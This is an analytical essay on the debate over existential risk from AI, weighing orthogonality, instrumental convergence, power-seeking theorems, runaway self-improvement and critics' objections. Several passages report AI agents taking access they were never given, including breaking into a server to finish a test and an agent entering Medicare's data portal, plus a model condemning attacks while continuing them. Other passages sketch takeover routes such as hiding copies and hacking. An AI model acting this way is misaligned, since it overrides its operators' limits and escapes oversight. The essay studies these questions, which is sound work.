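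Müller and Cannon argue that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, a greater version of what people have. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who may realize that the battle isn't worth winning. An AI that only plays Go is like the soldier, and it poses no threat because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it has to realize that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that an AI could realize this but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

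Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI that wants only paper clips, for example, could consider caring about ecosystems instead, but it could only compare the two goals by how many paper clips each would produce. By that standard, changing its goal is nearly always a mistake. It would change if a stronger machine offered it a huge number of paper clips to do so, but it would still be acting on its old goal.

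Häggström adds that an agent can consider a thought without accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", a Go-playing superintelligence will likewise reject the statement that killing everyone is bad in itself.

The reply's weak point, which Häggström acknowledges, is its assumption that "bad" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals. If there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them compels it to act on them, then the paper-clip machine would abandon its goal. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", since philosophers dispute all three parts. Even if all three are true, people might not be safe. If pleasure is the only thing of value, a perfectly moral machine might replace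 humanity with matter arranged to feel more pleasure.

I. J. Good's intelligent machine therefore need not be kind, and the argument is valid as long as the Tall Order is false. The replay of the AISI incident fits Häggström's view, since Mythos 5 often condemned such attacks when researchers asked about them but kept making them. A sceptic could say the model was repeating a moral judgement without understanding it.

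The gap between possible goals and likely ones is a bigger problem for step 3 than any ambiguity. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the move from possible to likely a "switcheroo". Müller and Cannon conclude that there is as yet no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, but that badly designed or used AI could do very significant damage. They add that they could be wrong and that the stakes justify further work. Häggström puts the risk over the next hundred years at around 10 per cent.

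### What random goals have in common

Instrumental convergence is supposed to make an AI's specific goals matter less, because nearly any goal would give it a reason to seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this idea with decision theory. He notes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he would probably fail. Similarly, even if resources would be useful to an AI, it may not be rational for the AI to pursue them.

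Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He gives each complete way the world could turn out, including Sia's own actions, a number for how much she wants it. He treats these numbers as random draws that are independent of one another, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it. Sia then picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

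Given any two options, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is acquiring vast resources and the other is dancing the Macarena. Biases appear only when there are more than two options or when one choice leads to another.

Suppose Sia has three options. *A* certainly leads to outcome 1, *B* certainly leads to outcome 2, and *C* leads to outcome 3 or 4, depending on a coin toss. Suppose also that the utilities of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected utility of *C* is the average of two draws, so it varies less, with a standard deviation of √(½² + ½²), or about 0.71. *C* still has an even chance of beating either *A* or *B* alone. But the best of three options usually has an unusually high expected utility, which *C* is less likely to have. *C* is best about 30 per cent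 of the time, against about 35 per cent each for *A* and *B*. Sia is therefore slightly biased against options whose outcomes depend on chance.

A larger bias appears if the agent can take one prize today or wait and choose between two others. Each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so she waits two times in three. If waiting lets her choose among nine prizes, she waits nine times in ten. Gallow finds a similar bias towards keeping her present desires, because she will usually get more of what she wants now if her future self still wants it. He finds no general bias towards survival, better technology, greater intelligence or more resources.

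Gallow shows that a bias towards having more choices does not always favour survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. She will usually play, because more of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger and her random desires give her no particular aversion to being dead. The biases Gallow describes can also conflict. In an online discussion of the paper, he said that an action that opens up more choices may also leave more to chance, and that he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

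The weakest assumption is that Sia's desires for different outcomes are unrelated. An agent that wants more cures for cancer will value many worlds with more cures highly, and money and laboratories help to reach most of those worlds. Real goals are more like this than like desires assigned independently to each possible future. Gallow himself has said that his way of spreading probabilities over desires is the place to object. But he chose it because risk advocates talk about goals drawn at random from an enormous space, and they can't rely on that picture only when it helps them. Other philosophers question different parts of the thesis. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that it needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality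 requires an agent to preserve its goals, which would remove the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible.

Gallow concludes that the biases he identifies "at best weakly support" the view that catastrophe is the default result of superintelligence. They may still be reasons to worry, and he thinks researchers have to study the danger by looking at the desires AI systems actually have.

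### From wanting power to taking over

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) separates three claims that step 4 tends to combine. The first is that power would help many agents achieve their goals, the second is that many agents will therefore pursue some power, and the third is that many will pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Very few people rob banks, and even fewer want to rule the world. The risk argument needs the third claim, but most of the evidence supports only the first two.

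In a well-known attempt to do better, Alex Turner and several colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 showing that, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does better by keeping more options open. Since being shut down is usually a single state with no way out, most rewards favour avoiding it. Turner later became a critic of counting arguments. Thorstad answers the theorem with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of states that an agent can move between but never leave. In every one, the agent counts sheep. By the same mathematics, most agents will now choose to go to Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep for ever is much the same as being shut down, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. If it wouldn't, engineers could easily make it harmless by giving it a Dreamland to enter.

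Thorstad also points out that someone who meets an old lady in the street can help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most of these options are wrong, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to choose a wrong one. The comparison depends on AI being fairly decent, which risk advocates doubt. But it shows that they need to support that doubt with an argument other than the theorem.

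Grace describes the same problem in terms of difficulty. Controlling the universe would probably help her find a good romance, but it would be so difficult that the idea is laughable. It would be easier for a superintelligence, but it is unclear whether it would be so much easier that takeover became the best plan for ordinary goals, such as increasing Amazon's market share. The incidents of 2026 show that some agents will take access they were never given when doing so involves little effort or risk. Breaking into a server to finish a test is much easier and less risky than starting a war with humanity, so these incidents support Thorstad's second claim far more than his third.

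### Whether self-improvement would run away

People have less chance of stopping a hostile AI if it becomes vastly more capable within days or months. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that this is improbable. His main target is an equation from Bostrom's 2014 book:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

If AI does the research, the effort grows with its intelligence, *I*. If the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I*, which makes the growth exponential, like compound interest. Bostrom supposes that the difficulty also falls in proportion to 1/*I*, which makes the rate proportional to *I*² and growth much faster. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that predicted, from similar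 growth in the human population, that the number of people would be infinite by 2026.

Bostrom justified the falling difficulty by appealing to the steady doubling of computing power, which he treated as the result of roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. According to one economic study, it took 18 times as much research to keep chips improving at the same pace in 2014 as in 1971. Drug research shows the same pattern, with the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research falling from more than 40 in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so that even a better angler, who will catch more, has only the difficult ones left.

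Bottlenecks add to the problem, because Amdahl's law implies that the steps nobody can speed up limit the whole process. Hardware also faces physical and financial limits, since the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom and new factories cost billions of dollars. Even when hardware improves, intelligence doesn't increase in proportion. Leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

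The 18-fold rise in chip research effort between 1971 and 2014 is less of an obstacle to runaway growth than it sounds. Computing power doubled about 21 times in that period, at one doubling every two years, so each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more research than the one before. If every doubling of AI's abilities also doubled the useful research it did, effort would grow much faster than difficulty, and progress would speed up. Thorstad's case therefore relies more on bottlenecks, and on the weak link between computing power and intelligence, than on ideas becoming harder to find.

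Events in 2026 make it hard to deny that AI can supply some of this effort, since Amodei attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI. But the agents that Kapoor and Narayanan's team tested could do the engineering for a research paper without being able to supply the judgement, as we would expect if there were a bottleneck. Thorstad denies that growth will keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement, not that it could accelerate for a while. He criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers for drawing a general rule from one early success, Alan Turing's work on computers. Generalizing from a few months of rapid progress is open to the same criticism. Those months justify a higher probability of runaway growth than Thorstad allowed in 2024, but showing that he was wrong would take several generations of AI, each needing less time and computing than the last.

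If Thorstad is right, step 5 loses its fastest and most frightening version, in which one system dominates the world before anyone can respond. A slower loss of control remains possible. Thorstad doesn't estimate that risk, but says those who argue for it have to explain how an AI would prevail while its rivals and governments had time to react, and how abilities such as hacking and persuasion would be enough. He notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. He also thinks that a distant danger might be better left to richer and better-informed generations. That point is much weaker now that people inside the leading companies think automated AI research could be close.

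### The corporation test

Most of the risk argument seems to apply to corporations as well. They pursue goals because doing so is profitable, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do things far beyond any individual's abilities. Grace argues that, by the reasoning of the basic case, corporations should be about to take the future away from humanity. People do worry about corporations, but hardly anyone expects them to cause extinction.

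The obvious reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go on strike. Corporations may also be too stupid or too inconsistent to take over. Grace accepts that any of these could be the relevant difference, but proponents of the risk argument then have to add it as a premise and show that AI differs from corporations in that way. This isn't hard to show for a superintelligence that can run its own power stations and factories. The comparison still holds for AI that depends on people to run them, and it gives some reason to expect ordinary laws and rivals to keep such systems in check.

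Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Grace thinks people owe their power to shared knowledge more than to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people for several years, even though it had hired John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists alive. She argues that we therefore shouldn't expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than any human to outdo whole societies. Such an AI may also gain little power by working if its owners keep the money it earns.

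This is a strong objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman machine could take over at once. It is weaker against a million copies of that machine, which could share what they learn and would amount to a society of their own. Grace acknowledges this and guesses that AI will probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. If so, this gap in the argument is more a reason to expect a slower loss of control than to expect none, and she says the same of several other gaps on her list.

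Despite finding many gaps in the argument, she thinks existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", because enough of the open questions could turn out badly. She doesn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely, though. Her view directly challenges Yudkowsky and Soares, but not someone who puts the chance at one in ten.

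## The objections most common in the press

Critics in the press often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, that the real danger is foolish or malicious people, or that somebody would notice a dangerous machine and switch it off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected these three arguments from articles and interviews, because academic journals had seldom examined them, and wrote each one out as premises and a conclusion. They think all three contain something true, but that none is a good reason to pay less attention to existential risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so their versions are worth comparing with what the critics wrote.

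### Extinction and the harms of today

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered the pause letter within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harm AI companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They also thought describing AI as a powerful mind shifts blame away from the people who make it, since "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products produce.

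That June, an editorial in the scientific journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, the editors argued that such talk encourages investment, weakens calls for regulation, feeds a race between countries and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion.

The fullest account of how the distraction would work is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. It points out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. Rules meant for a future superintelligence can also get in the way of rules for the present. For example, a limit on the open release of models might keep a dangerous system from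 spreading, but it might also make AI less transparent and help monopolies. Richards and colleagues didn't want research on extinction to stop, but they denied that the danger deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

Most people who make this argument oppose the AI companies and want stricter rules for them now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found it suspicious that the executives' warnings came just as Americans were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has also made the argument, and Nick Clegg made a similar one while he was at Meta.

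In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies turn the conversation to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

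Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains both the funding and the fear more simply. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, but usually by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the argument predicts. Public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown.

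This evidence shows that politicians and the public still cared about present harms, but not how much more they would have cared if nobody had mentioned extinction. A defender can also drop most of the first premise, because what Richards and colleagues say about limited attention would be true even if every executive were sincere and no investor were interested. Swoboda and colleagues allow for some trade-offs of this kind. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction. Other work could both reduce present harms and help prevent extinction, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does today may make other existential risks worse.

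### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, the two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would see different subjects in the same tone.

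Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how significant they would be. Not every experiment used all three ratings. These are the changes among people who read the extinction headlines:

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
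| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the increases of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 were statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that fits the distraction argument, narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the larger Study 3 did not replicate it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Study 3 could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points but not one of 0.4. In that study, all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause immediate harms.

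Those results are decent evidence against the claim in BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) that misinformation and lost privacy look inconsequential beside human annihilation. But the experiments measured what people feel shortly after reading five headlines, and a person can rate every danger nine out of ten without having to choose between them. A Senate committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on data centres, and a foundation can give each dollar to only one cause.

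Hoes described the result modestly, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* went further and said the distraction claim "simply is not true". A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is closer to the evidence. It treats the experiments as a reason to doubt that individuals are distracted, but leaves open whether funding and regulators' attention are diverted.

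The limited evidence about institutions is mixed. The UK House of Lords accepted much of the argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it would not rule out catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilization, while people became more concerned when they heard about jobs or mental health. If so, warnings of extinction probably hadn't drawn much attention away from present harms by 2025. Coxon's posts changed the situation suddenly in September 2026, so researchers could compare the number of hearings, bills and grants on present harms in the months before and after.

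### Effects and truth

Even if the distraction is real and large, each of the six steps in the risk argument is as likely as before. A patient who learns that she has cancer may forget to take her insulin, and her doctor should plan for that, but it does not affect whether she has a tumour.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to people who think AI companies invented the danger. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is a good answer to the claim that the companies invented the danger, but it doesn't address Lennard's point that talk of the danger is convenient for executives, whatever they believe.

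How much distraction is acceptable depends on how likely the catastrophe is, so the critics can't avoid the question of probability. The philosopher Huw Price, replying to *Nature*, proposed that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) complained that the editors had dismissed leading scientists' warnings even though they lacked comparable expertise.

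Richards and colleagues liken this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. They point out that if extinction counts as infinitely bad, it outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. They are right to reject that calculation, but the case for concern doesn't depend on treating extinction as infinitely bad. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. Legislators could reasonably delay some other AI bills to address the first risk, but not the second.

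*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It said that industry leaders who signed the extinction statement should have shut down their data centres if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. That was a fair challenge in 2023, but it has less force against people like Lifland, who want a pause. In *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026), the security specialist Rob T. Lee proposed a more personal test of sincerity, asking which of the people quoting a 10 per cent chance of death within a decade had cashed in their retirement savings. But someone who believes that figure still has a 90 per cent chance of needing the money.

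Risk advocates have most reason to listen when their warnings might make the danger worse. If talk of doomsday pushes governments into a race for military AI, as *Nature*'s editors feared, even someone who accepts all six steps should be careful how they warn others.

### Superintelligence and ordinary security

In September 2026 a new form of this kind of objection appeared, about computer security. On 18 June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government says there is no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's health records.

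Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that fear of superintelligence makes such failures more likely. He says people who believe a superintelligence can by definition get past any lock conclude that locks can't prevent extinction, so they put all their hopes in alignment. He quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that in the long run the only recourse is to make AI systems not want to do bad things. Korman concludes that the doomers "are the risk". Lee similarly complained that nobody in the room represented cybersecurity when Hinton and two others briefed senators on AI's dangers on 16 September.

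Korman's mechanism is more plausible than the older ones because the people who may be distracted are also the people who have to secure the systems. But he needs evidence that their beliefs caused the lapse, because a company in a hurry might neglect security whatever its staff thought about superintelligence. If Korman is right, companies whose staff worry most about superintelligence should have worse security than equally advanced rivals, and outside auditors could check this.

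The reasoning he describes would be a mistake even for someone who expects superintelligence. Weaker systems will come first, and ordinary security measures can contain many of them while researchers work on alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between the two fields. They observe that AI safety researchers have treated the summer's break-ins largely as a crisis for alignment.

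### Human frailty

Many commentators think the whole problem is human failings, such as poor security. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is much more afraid of people who will use AI to oppress and kill others than of AI killing everyone.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human ignorance, carelessness or malice, so reducing those failings would reduce the risk. Society has many other reasons to reduce them, so it has little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

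They agree that better human conduct would make many dangers smaller, but they don't think the conclusion follows. Finding out which failings matter most may require studying a takeover in detail. They also doubt the first premise, since researchers who have never met could each do something harmless and together produce something dangerous. A defender could call that a failure of coordination, but if every accident with technology counts as human frailty, the premise is trivial and gives no guidance on what to fix. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough to manage the risk.

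A better version of the argument would drop "little need" and name particular failings. If Anthropic's testing partner had set up its systems correctly, none of the four incidents that Anthropic reported would have happened, whatever the model's tendencies. A better-behaved model would also have prevented them. When an accident requires both a careless person and a badly behaved machine, it makes sense to correct whichever is easier and more reliable to correct, which at present is often the person. A defender who extends this argument to superintelligence would have to show that people can keep fixing such failings faster than machines find them.

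### Chances to intervene

The last argument is that a superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten anyone, and people could step in at any of them. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and then fail to shut it down. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he thought AI did pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

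Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after someone has built a superintelligence would work, because it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, get weapons by hacking and hide copies of itself. They find the checkpoint before anyone builds one more promising, but developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and competition gives them a reason to play down the danger. No leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

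In reply, they come close to assuming what they have to prove, because they give the superintelligence whatever ability it needs to pass each checkpoint. Hidden copies still need data centres, which need electricity, spare parts and people to maintain them. Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would understand this and try to preserve humanity, because it would need people as we need oxygen-producing plants. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI would kill everyone before machines can run mines, power stations and chip factories by themselves, but a weaker one to a permanent loss of control. People keep plants alive without consulting them, and a machine that depended on human labour might treat humans the same way.

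Richards and colleagues also expect the checkpoints to give warning. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies backed a slowdown in response to a warning, though Amodei later rejected a pause. Schmidt's confidence that people would notice looks less secure, since Australia's government learned of the intrusion into Medicare's portal twelve weeks after it happened. Richards and colleagues give one clear reason to intervene, if governments build autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction. They don't say what observation should stop a company from training its next model, which is the decision people will face before a superintelligence exists.

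## Do the critics answer the strongest version of the argument?

Objections in newspapers and interviews are usually short, and people who warn of the risk tend to treat them as the best that sceptics can offer. They complain that rebuttals are few, shallow or personal. Sceptics complain that the case for the risk is scattered over thousands of blog posts, changes whenever someone answers it, and has no standard statement to refute.

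### The shortage of serious rebuttals

In January 2025 Swoboda and colleagues wrote that "hardly any scholarly publications" developed a rigorous case against the risk, and named Müller and Cannon's paper as the exception. They slightly overstated the shortage, since Thorstad's peer-reviewed paper against the singularity hypothesis was already out. They also found loose language on both sides. The AI executive Aidan Gomez used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and Bengio did much the same with "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential". This makes it easy for the two sides to argue about different claims, because evidence that AI could help to kill a million people doesn't show that it could end humanity.

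The scientist Michael Nielsen spent several months reading and talking to people before he decided that the risk was real. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) lists four books that argue for extraordinary dangers. He was surprised to find nothing of similar depth arguing that the dangers are ordinary ones that people know how to handle. Too often, he wrote, the rebuttal was "mere proof by ridicule". He recommended three short exceptions: LeCun and Zador's article about the Terminator, Grace's list of gaps, and David Krueger's 2019 list of sensible rules of thumb that the case for the risk fails to satisfy. But two of the three came from people who take the danger seriously. Grace thinks the risk is a reasonable concern, and Krueger later co-wrote a warning about extreme AI risks with Bengio and Hinton.

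Nielsen's complaint was fairer in 2023 than it is now. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay is close to the work he was looking for. Belrose and Pope, Thorstad, and Barnett and colleagues have also published long rebuttals since he wrote. All of them name a premise they reject and dispute a particular published defence of it. The complaint still applies to most of what investors and chief executives say in interviews.

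In July 2024, Bengio made the charge at greater length in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He replies to thirteen groups of doubters, from people who think AGI is impossible to people who think treaties won't work. He says many of their arguments are only the intuitions "of people who feel certain that there is no danger".

Some people say that AI merely predicts the next word, or will never be conscious. Bengio answers that the danger depends on a system's abilities and goals, however it works inside. Others accept that AGI is possible but doubt that superintelligence is. He replies that AI only has to match the best human AI researchers, because a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it nonstop.

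Bengio's most detailed reply is to people who trust companies to build well-behaved AI. Suppose a company gives a system a main goal *G* and a safety rule *S*, written in ordinary language. If the system can easily achieve *G* without breaking *S* under any interpretation, there is no problem. If it's hard, a capable system will search for an action that achieves *G* and satisfies the letter of *S*, much as a company's lawyers look for ways to raise profits within the letter of the law. Legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do this with a superintelligence.

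Bengio replies well to the objections he chose, but he words them himself, and LeCun is the only critic he names. Grace had asked in 2022 how close an AI's values would have to be to human values, and Thorstad had asked why an AI that finds power useful would go as far as taking over. Bengio addresses neither question, so a sceptic could fairly accuse him of answering the popular version of the critics' argument.

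He also asks for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. That standard is reasonable for that conclusion, but many critics defend a weaker one. In the forum discussion *What is the best critique of AI existential risk arguments?*, the person asking equated the question with asking for the best argument that the risk is below 1 per cent. Several people replied that good critiques exist but that none could justify so much confidence about machines nobody has built. A critic who persuades a reader to lower an estimate from 50 per cent to 10 per cent has achieved a great deal without coming near that standard.

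### The missing standard statement

Barnett and colleagues chose to criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they lacked a more standard statement of the argument. They had a point, since risk advocates disagree about what the main argument is. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, thinks the strongest one is that somebody could build a dangerous AI on purpose. When Bengio explains why an AI would want to survive, he first suggests that a few people might give it that goal because they would welcome AI overlords, and only then turns to instrumental convergence. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give to anyone who used it, not a rogue machine. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require a malicious human. A critic could refute any one of these arguments and still be told that the main one is different.

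*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists several distinct arguments for the same conclusion and treats their spread as "(weak) evidence against their quality", since weak arguments are easy to invent and one strong argument would be enough. But there may be several arguments because things could go wrong in several ways. If three independent arguments for catastrophe each have a 10 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If a critic completely refutes one of them, that chance falls to 19 per cent.

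This suggests a way to tell a case that rests on several arguments from one that changes when challenged. Someone who gives up an argument should lower their estimate of the risk, and if they don't, the argument wasn't one of their reasons for it. The arguments also aren't fully independent, because nearly all of them assume that very capable AI is coming. A critic who refuted that premise would weaken them together.

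Bostrom's book, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and Grace's own summary all set out premises that a critic can deny, so it is an exaggeration to say that there is nothing to refute. Thorstad and Gallow easily found specific claims to attack.

Sceptics also complain that the story of how everyone dies is always vague. Nielsen heard this from an AI investor and sympathized, but he thinks some of the vagueness is unavoidable. The most convincing argument for extinction would be a detailed recipe for causing it, and publishing the recipe would create the danger. A very strong argument would also tend to prevent the disaster it predicts. If someone had proved in 1940 that atomic bombs would set fire to the atmosphere, people would not have built them. And if a human can describe a plan in detail, the plan does not require superhuman intelligence.

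These obstacles make it hard to describe step 5 of the risk argument, in which people fail to stop a hostile system, but they don't justify vagueness about step 3, in which training produces goals that developers didn't intend. Explaining why training should do this, or which experiment would show that it doesn't, doesn't make the world more dangerous. Nielsen himself thinks the arguments on both sides "aren't very good". He compares the debate unfavourably with physics, where the evidence for time dilation was strong enough to persuade people who found it absurd. In AI, he says, few people change their minds on big questions unless their friends do.

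### Two surveys of what sceptics have written

Yampolskiy's survey lists 35 kinds of objection to AI risk under six headings and builds on earlier lists, including one by Alan Turing. Many are weak, such as the objection that AI can't hurt anyone because it has no body. But the survey also includes the claim that developers don't pick an AI at random from all possible minds, which is central to the best reply to counting arguments, and the claim that an AI would have a drive to survive only if someone programmed it in.

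Yampolskiy calls sceptics smart and ethical, then offers six explanations for their views: they aren't experts, they are experts in the wrong part of AI, they are sceptics by profession, they haven't read the literature, they have seen only weak versions of the argument, or they are biased, often by money. He leaves out the possibility that someone competent has read the best work and found a gap in it. Grace did this, and published a list of the gaps she found the following year.

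*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) covers much more material, including interviews, magazine articles and blog posts. It sorts this material "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". This sorting assumes the skeptics are wrong before the reader has seen the evidence, and some of the replies are weaker than the objections. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who put the chance of things going well by default at 90 per cent, argued that AI systems will probably fail in small ways before they fail in ways that could kill everyone, and that people will learn from the small failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that this "is not necessarily true". The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They respond that the field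 has produced many publications, which doesn't show that the publications will be useful.

They also quote Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, who said that doomsday scenarios involve a long chain of ifs and that a single failure would prevent the apocalypse. They call this incorrect because AI is already harmful. Shermer is right about the chain, but a long chain can still leave a substantial risk. If each of six steps is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 26 per cent. The useful dispute would be over which steps are much less likely than that 80 per cent.

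The two surveys are therefore good evidence that plenty of criticism existed by 2023, but not of its quality. A reader who relied on them would conclude that nobody had made the objections well.

### The motivation gap

Even if most criticism of the argument is poor, the argument may still be unsound. The blogger titotal, a sceptic about AI risk, explains why with a story in *Motivation gaps*, a post from April 2024. Two well-prepared missionaries visit a man who has never thought about religion. He waits for atheists to visit and give their side, but none do, and when he looks for them online he finds mostly crude jokes. He concludes that God probably exists. His mistake is to forget that people who believe in hell have a strong reason to go door to door, while most atheists would rather spend their time on other things.

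People who think AI may kill everyone have good reason to spend years perfecting the case, while people who find the idea silly usually read an article or two and move on. Those who do write rebuttals tend to have another motive, such as anger, politics, dislike of particular people or the fun of mocking them, and it often shows in their writing. We should therefore expect weak criticism whether or not the risk argument is right, so finding it tells us little. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader gives the argument a 10 per cent chance of being right, and that its critics would be weak 90 per cent of the time if it were right and 80 per cent of the time if it were wrong. Finding that the critics are weak should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11 per cent.

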